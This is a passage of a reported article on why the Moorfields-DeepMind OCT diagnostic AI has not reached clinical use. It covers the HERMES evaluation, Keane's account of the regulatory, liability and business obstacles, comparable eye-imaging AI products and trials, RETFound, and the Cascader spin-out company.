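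Greater Manchester was a harder test. The region had introduced teleophthalmology as an ordinary service during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the HERMES researchers planned to study it at 12 practices. By February 2023 the plan covered only three, and according to the protocol, Manchester had "failed to fully establish" the service. The follow-up study recruited 17 patients. Sharma and colleagues found gaps in training, too little support, and poor communication between the optometrists, the hospital and the technology suppliers. The service relied on people to read the scans, so a more accurate algorithm would not have removed these problems.

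### How long the evidence took

In 2018 the partners planned to start prospective trials in 2019. The HERMES contract began in March 2020, the month of Britain's first Covid-19 lockdown, and the first patient joined in July 2021. Recruitment ended in March 2023. The researchers submitted the full report that September, and the journal accepted it in March 2025. It came out in December 2025, five years and nine months after the contract began.

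Recruiting patients took just under 21 months, close to the 19 planned in the protocol. Analysis, review and publication took another 32 months. Meanwhile, the algorithm was becoming dated. In 2022 Han and colleagues called it "arguably most advanced" in ophthalmology, but a year later the hospital's protocol added the words "of its time".

By the time the full results appeared, the system was more than seven years old, and researchers had still not tested whether using it helped patients. Testing that would have required another trial, in which doctors acted on the system's recommendations.

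## Keane's later explanation and his own company (2024 to 2026)

In 2020 Keane had compared the research system to a concept car. In *The Ecosystem of Artificial Intelligence*, Keane (2024) placed most of the problem outside the system. He wrote that medical AI had reached the stage of electric lighting in the 1870s, when inventors had a prototype bulb but no reliable power supply, no grid, and no way to connect customers or measure what they used. He argued that a medical AI system similarly needs links to scanners and administrative systems, an interface that clinicians find easy to use, a business model and forward-looking regulation. He also acknowledged limits in the technology itself, writing that the prototype bulb "fizzles out after two hours' use".

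In February 2025, Keane gave Jones his fullest list of obstacles. It begins with the need to rewrite the code and collect clinical evidence, which he had talked about since 2019, and then covers problems that even an accurate, approved product would face.

### Distribution and liability

Keane said that getting a device approved takes years, a lot of money and thousands of pages of paperwork. Someone then has to distribute the software, market it and support its users. He thought a hospital was badly placed to do this because its "bread and butter is caring for patients", not customer support for a clinic in Sheffield. He said a hospital could not take on the legal liability either, and asked Jones what would happen if someone in Brazil went blind and wanted to sue.

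This is convincing for a product sold around the world, but less so for software that a health service runs for its own patients. Scotland's diabetic eye-screening service has used an automated grader, iGradingM, for more than a decade. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025), a survey of approved eye-imaging software that Keane co-wrote, shows the product passing from a company to National Services Scotland, an NHS body. The grader has a simple job, deciding whether a photograph shows any diabetic damage, and a single national programme uses it. Under those conditions, a public body can evidently look after medical software.

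Distribution and liability explain why Moorfields needed a company, and what it lacked after Google stopped developing the product with it, but they don't explain the delay during the years with Google, which had lawyers, engineers and customers all over the world.

Keane told Jones that a hospital in that position can license its algorithm to an established business, such as a maker of eye scanners or electronic health records, or start its own company. He did not say which he preferred.

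### Who would pay

Either kind of company needs paying customers. Keane wondered whether it should charge for each use, sell subscriptions, or give the software away. He said the NHS would not pay without "pretty strong evidence" of better health or economic benefits. HERMES did not provide that evidence for the AI, because the net benefit it estimated came from remote review by specialists. According to AOP, Keane also pointed out in early 2024 that Britain already has advanced diabetic eye screening by trained people, so developers would have to show that an AI system improves on it.

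In his 2024 essay, Keane cited a study of American insurance claims to show how little hospitals use the devices that regulators have approved. He wrote that it had looked at 500 devices and found only two with more than 10,000 claims. The count of two is right, but 500 is roughly how many AI devices the FDA had authorised by then. The study, *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), searched 11 billion claims made between January 2018 and June 2023 for billing codes specific to AI and found codes for just 16 procedures. Analysis of the heart's arteries had 67,306 claims and detection of diabetic eye disease had 15,097. Twelve of the 16 procedures had fewer than 1,000.

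Keane was right that uptake was low, but these figures understate the use of medical AI. American hospitals usually bill for AI in radiology under ordinary codes, so the researchers could not count it, and half of the 16 procedures had had a code for about a year or less. In *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, Liao and colleagues (2026) used more recent data on about 16 million American adults with commercial insurance and found fast growth from a very low base. Doctors used AI services that had their own codes 335 times in 2018 and 6,939 times in 2023. Over the whole period, only about one patient in 2,000 received such a service, and three quarters of the services were the same heart test.

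The claims study also raises a concern about the business model for AI in eye care. Medicare's national rate for the heart analysis was $930.34, while its 2021 rate for an AI reading of a diabetic patient's retina was $45.36. A company that sells eye software has to recover the cost of trials and approval from much smaller payments.

Keane's counts of approved devices are inconsistent. In early 2024 he told optometrists that the FDA had cleared more than 500 medical AI systems, and in July he gave the total as 882. Yet in February 2025 he told Jones that about 500 were "making their way through" the FDA's approval system. He may have been repeating the old total for cleared devices. The FDA updated its public list on 4 September 2026, according to its *CDRH New*. The list now has 1,614 devices, 1,230 of them in radiology, by Mesko's count in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based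 Medical Devices*.

### Evidence for every scanner

Keane also expected differences between scanners to cause trouble. He told Jones that a big company that takes on an algorithm will want it to work on the company's own machine first, and will add other makes later, if at all. If the company claims that the software runs on any OCT machine, "the regulators will want evidence for every existing OCT machine". That evidence could be hard to get, because AI systems are "quite brittle" and may fail on a different machine.

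The Moorfields-DeepMind system had trouble with scanners both in 2018 and in HERMES, which supports Keane's point about brittleness. His point about regulators, however, applies mainly to the United States. Ong and colleagues report that the FDA requires makers to validate their software on each new imaging device, and that its approvals for eye-imaging AI name the cameras a clinic may use. They found no sign of a similar requirement in the EU or Australia. A responsible company would test its software on every scanner anyway, but the legal barrier in Europe seems to be lower than Keane implied.

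In the same survey, Ong and colleagues found 36 approved products on sale in July 2024, 35 of them in the EU and three in the United States. Twenty-nine analysed photographs of the retina, most of them to detect diabetic eye disease. Seven analysed OCT scans, and none of those had American approval. The OCT products outlined or measured features such as fluid and retinal layers, and the survey lists none that recommended how urgently a patient should see a specialist. The researchers left out AI built into scanners, so there were probably more OCT tools.

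Of these seven OCT products, five had only retrospective studies in the published literature and two had no published studies. The Moorfields-DeepMind system already had a large retrospective study, by De Fauw and colleagues, in 2018. Some makers got OCT software approved in Europe without publishing a prospective trial, though they may hold unpublished evidence. Deciding who needs urgent treatment, as the Moorfields-DeepMind system did, also carries more risk than measuring fluid. A narrower version that only measured fluid on Topcon scans might have been easier to approve, but it would have done little to shorten Keane's queue.

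His prediction about manufacturers has held up well. *Zeiss' AI-driven tool gets CE mark for OCT scans* (Dharma, 2025) reports that the German scanner maker Zeiss received a CE mark for CIRRUS PathFinder in August 2025. The tool picks out abnormal slices in a scan of the macula so that clinicians can focus on them. Zeiss built it into the software of its own Cirrus scanners, so nobody has to export the scan to another program. This avoids the file size and format problems that HERMES ran into, but it doesn't help optometrists who own a different make of scanner.

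According to the editorial *Artificial Intelligence and Eye Disease*, medical AI in the EU needs a CE mark in 2026 and its maker must keep monitoring its performance, and the EU's AI Act will add duties on transparency and fairness. Britain accepts the CE mark. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), most AI devices reach the US market after their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, and makers can have certain future changes agreed in advance.

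### An OCT system that changed referrals

Researchers in Hong Kong have since tested a different OCT system in a trial where the AI's output affected patients' care. The Moorfields-DeepMind system never had such a trial. The Hong Kong system checks for diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the macula in people with diabetes. Screening programmes usually rely on photographs, which show only indirect signs of the swelling, so they send many people to specialists unnecessarily. A team at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) developed the AI to analyse a follow-up OCT scan when a patient's photograph looks suspicious.

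*An AI-Based OCT System to Detect Diabetic Macular Edema* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the system in two steps. Between February 2020 and July 2023, the researchers recruited 603 patients with diabetes and ran the AI without letting it influence care, much as the HERMES researchers did. Its sensitivity was 98.8% and its specificity 90.7%, according to Insight, an Australian eye-care magazine.

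The researchers then randomly assigned 276 patients with suspected oedema to either the usual referral route or one that used the AI. Every patient on the usual route went to a specialist, and 69.1% of those referrals were false alarms, compared with 24.1% on the AI route. On the AI route, 86.5% of the patients without oedema avoided a referral, and the researchers found no missed cases.

Ophthalmologists read the AI's report together with the report on the photograph and decided whom to refer, according to Retina Today. The trial had no group in which ophthalmologists read OCT scans without the AI, so some of the benefit may have come from adding an OCT scan rather than from the AI. In HERMES, specialists who looked at scans without AI removed nearly all the false urgent referrals.

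The Hong Kong system's task was also easier. It looked for one disease in patients a screening programme had already selected, whereas the Moorfields-DeepMind system had to sort many diseases by urgency, on whatever scanners the high-street practices owned. Only 7.2% of the scans in the silent stage were ungradable. The result shows that AI reading of OCT scans can work in a real referral service, at least for a narrow question. But more than six years passed between the start of the silent stage and publication in June 2026, so the slow pace of HERMES was not unique to Moorfields.

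### Research uses and RETFound

Keane responded to the delay partly by looking for uses that avoid the approval process. According to AOP, he said in early 2024 that the most important application of AI would be in planning and recruiting for clinical trials, rather than in direct patient care. Trials often fail because of recruitment problems, and an AI system could search a clinic's scans for patients who might be eligible. Once a new treatment was approved, the system could also look for patients who might be suitable for it.

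Keane said that such uses "don't necessarily require regulatory approval". That is easier to accept for trial recruitment, because researchers examine each candidate before enrolling them. A system that chooses patients for a treatment comes close to the legal definition of a medical device. Neither use would get a patient with wet AMD to a specialist sooner.

His group at UCL also developed RETFound, a foundation model trained on 1.6 million retinal images, which was published in *Nature* in 2023 and released openly. Other developers can adapt a foundation model to particular tasks with far fewer examples than they would need to train a model from scratch. Keane told Jones that researchers were already adapting RETFound for use in China and Brazil. In his 2024 essay he described it as a research tool for eye disease and for oculomics, the use of eye scans to study the rest of the body, including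 the risk of a heart attack or Parkinson's disease.

Giving the model away gives people access to an algorithm, but lack of access was never the main problem at Moorfields. Anyone who adapts RETFound for patient care still has to turn the result into a medical device and test it locally. Keane acknowledged that much is still unknown. He told Jones that a tool developed for white Irish people might not work well for Indigenous Australians, and that separate models for Dublin and Auckland might be better than one for the whole world.

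A project in Western Australia was due to use work from Keane's group in a very different population. In October 2024 the Lions Eye Institute announced A$5 million from the state government's Pilbara healthcare initiative for its outreach service, Lions Outback Vision. The money was for a mobile retinal camera with built-in AI to screen for diabetic eye disease and other conditions in the remote Pilbara region, where Jones says most people are Indigenous. In February 2025 Jones wrote that the UCL group's algorithm was "about to make a practical impact" there. Four months later Keane told Evans that nothing he had worked on was yet used in real-world clinical care, so the camera was presumably not in routine use by then. The project is in any case separate from the 2018 system and uses a camera instead of an OCT scanner.

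### Cascader

In May 2025 Moorfields, UCL and the scanner maker Topcon launched Cascader, a London company that plans to turn algorithms from the hospital and university into products. According to Topcon Healthcare, Keane is a co-founder of Cascader and its chief medical advisor, so he has a commercial interest in the view that medical AI needs a company behind it. He spoke to Jones three months before the launch, when planning was probably well under way. But he had argued since at least 2020 that academics have to work with industry, so he did not invent the argument to promote Cascader.

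The company will start with macular diseases, including AMD, and build on the DeepMind collaboration and RETFound. Moorfields Eye Hospital's *New company launched to advance AI-driven eyecare* (2025) says revenue from the partnership will benefit the NHS and patients.

Cascader addresses several items on Keane's list. A company can sell and support software and take on liability in a way that a hospital cannot. Its chief operating officer, Ege Ilicak, has experience building quality management systems, which research groups rarely have. Topcon provides money, scanners and an online platform for images. Moorfields provides access to its research collection, INSIGHT, which by 2026 held more than 35 million images, including over 10 million from Topcon machines.

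Keane's warning about manufacturers is also relevant to this arrangement. Topcon, which funds Cascader, makes scanners and would gain if the software worked best on them. According to the survey by Ong and colleagues, Topcon already owns two OCT tools with CE marks, one of which measures fluid in wet AMD. Cascader has not said publicly that it will favour Topcon machines. If it did, the software would be less useful to practices with other makes.

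In early 2026 Cascader announced a partnership with Specsavers, a large chain of opticians. Specsavers says the aim is to find the best ways of using AI in optometry, but the announcement names no product or trial. Mike Horler, who works for both companies, outlined the idea in OT's *Exploring the integration of AI in practice* (2026). An optometrist who was unsure about a patient could run the AI to get the probability of a condition and a suggested referral, but would still make the decision. Keane described something similar in 2018, except that he imagined the algorithm checking people who simply walked in for a scan.

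Many of the practical questions from 2025 were still open. Paul Morris, a director at Specsavers, asked whether the AI would work with the equipment Specsavers practices already had or whether they would need to buy more. He said "we don't know" how it would fit into existing funding, and that the companies first had to prove it worked. The speakers on stage at the same trade show talked about an "AI chasm", the term Keane and Topol had used eight years earlier.

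Keane sounded optimistic when he spoke at the opening of a Topcon innovation centre in London in April 2026. OT's *THINC EMEA opens in London's Knowledge Quarter* reports that he recalled the excitement over the DeepMind results and said that "going from code to clinic is a little bit harder". He was keen to bring Cascader's technology to Moorfields and especially to the high street, where many optometrists now have OCT machines. He compared this to every general practitioner in the country having an MRI or CT scanner.

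Cascader's chief executive, Peter Thomas, hoped to have the first regulated products "within 18 months or so", according to HTN's *Moorfields spin-out partners with Specsavers to harness potential of AI tech* (March 2026). That would be about autumn 2027, nine years after the *Nature Medicine* paper. As of December 2026, the company does not appear to have announced an approved product or a clinical trial.
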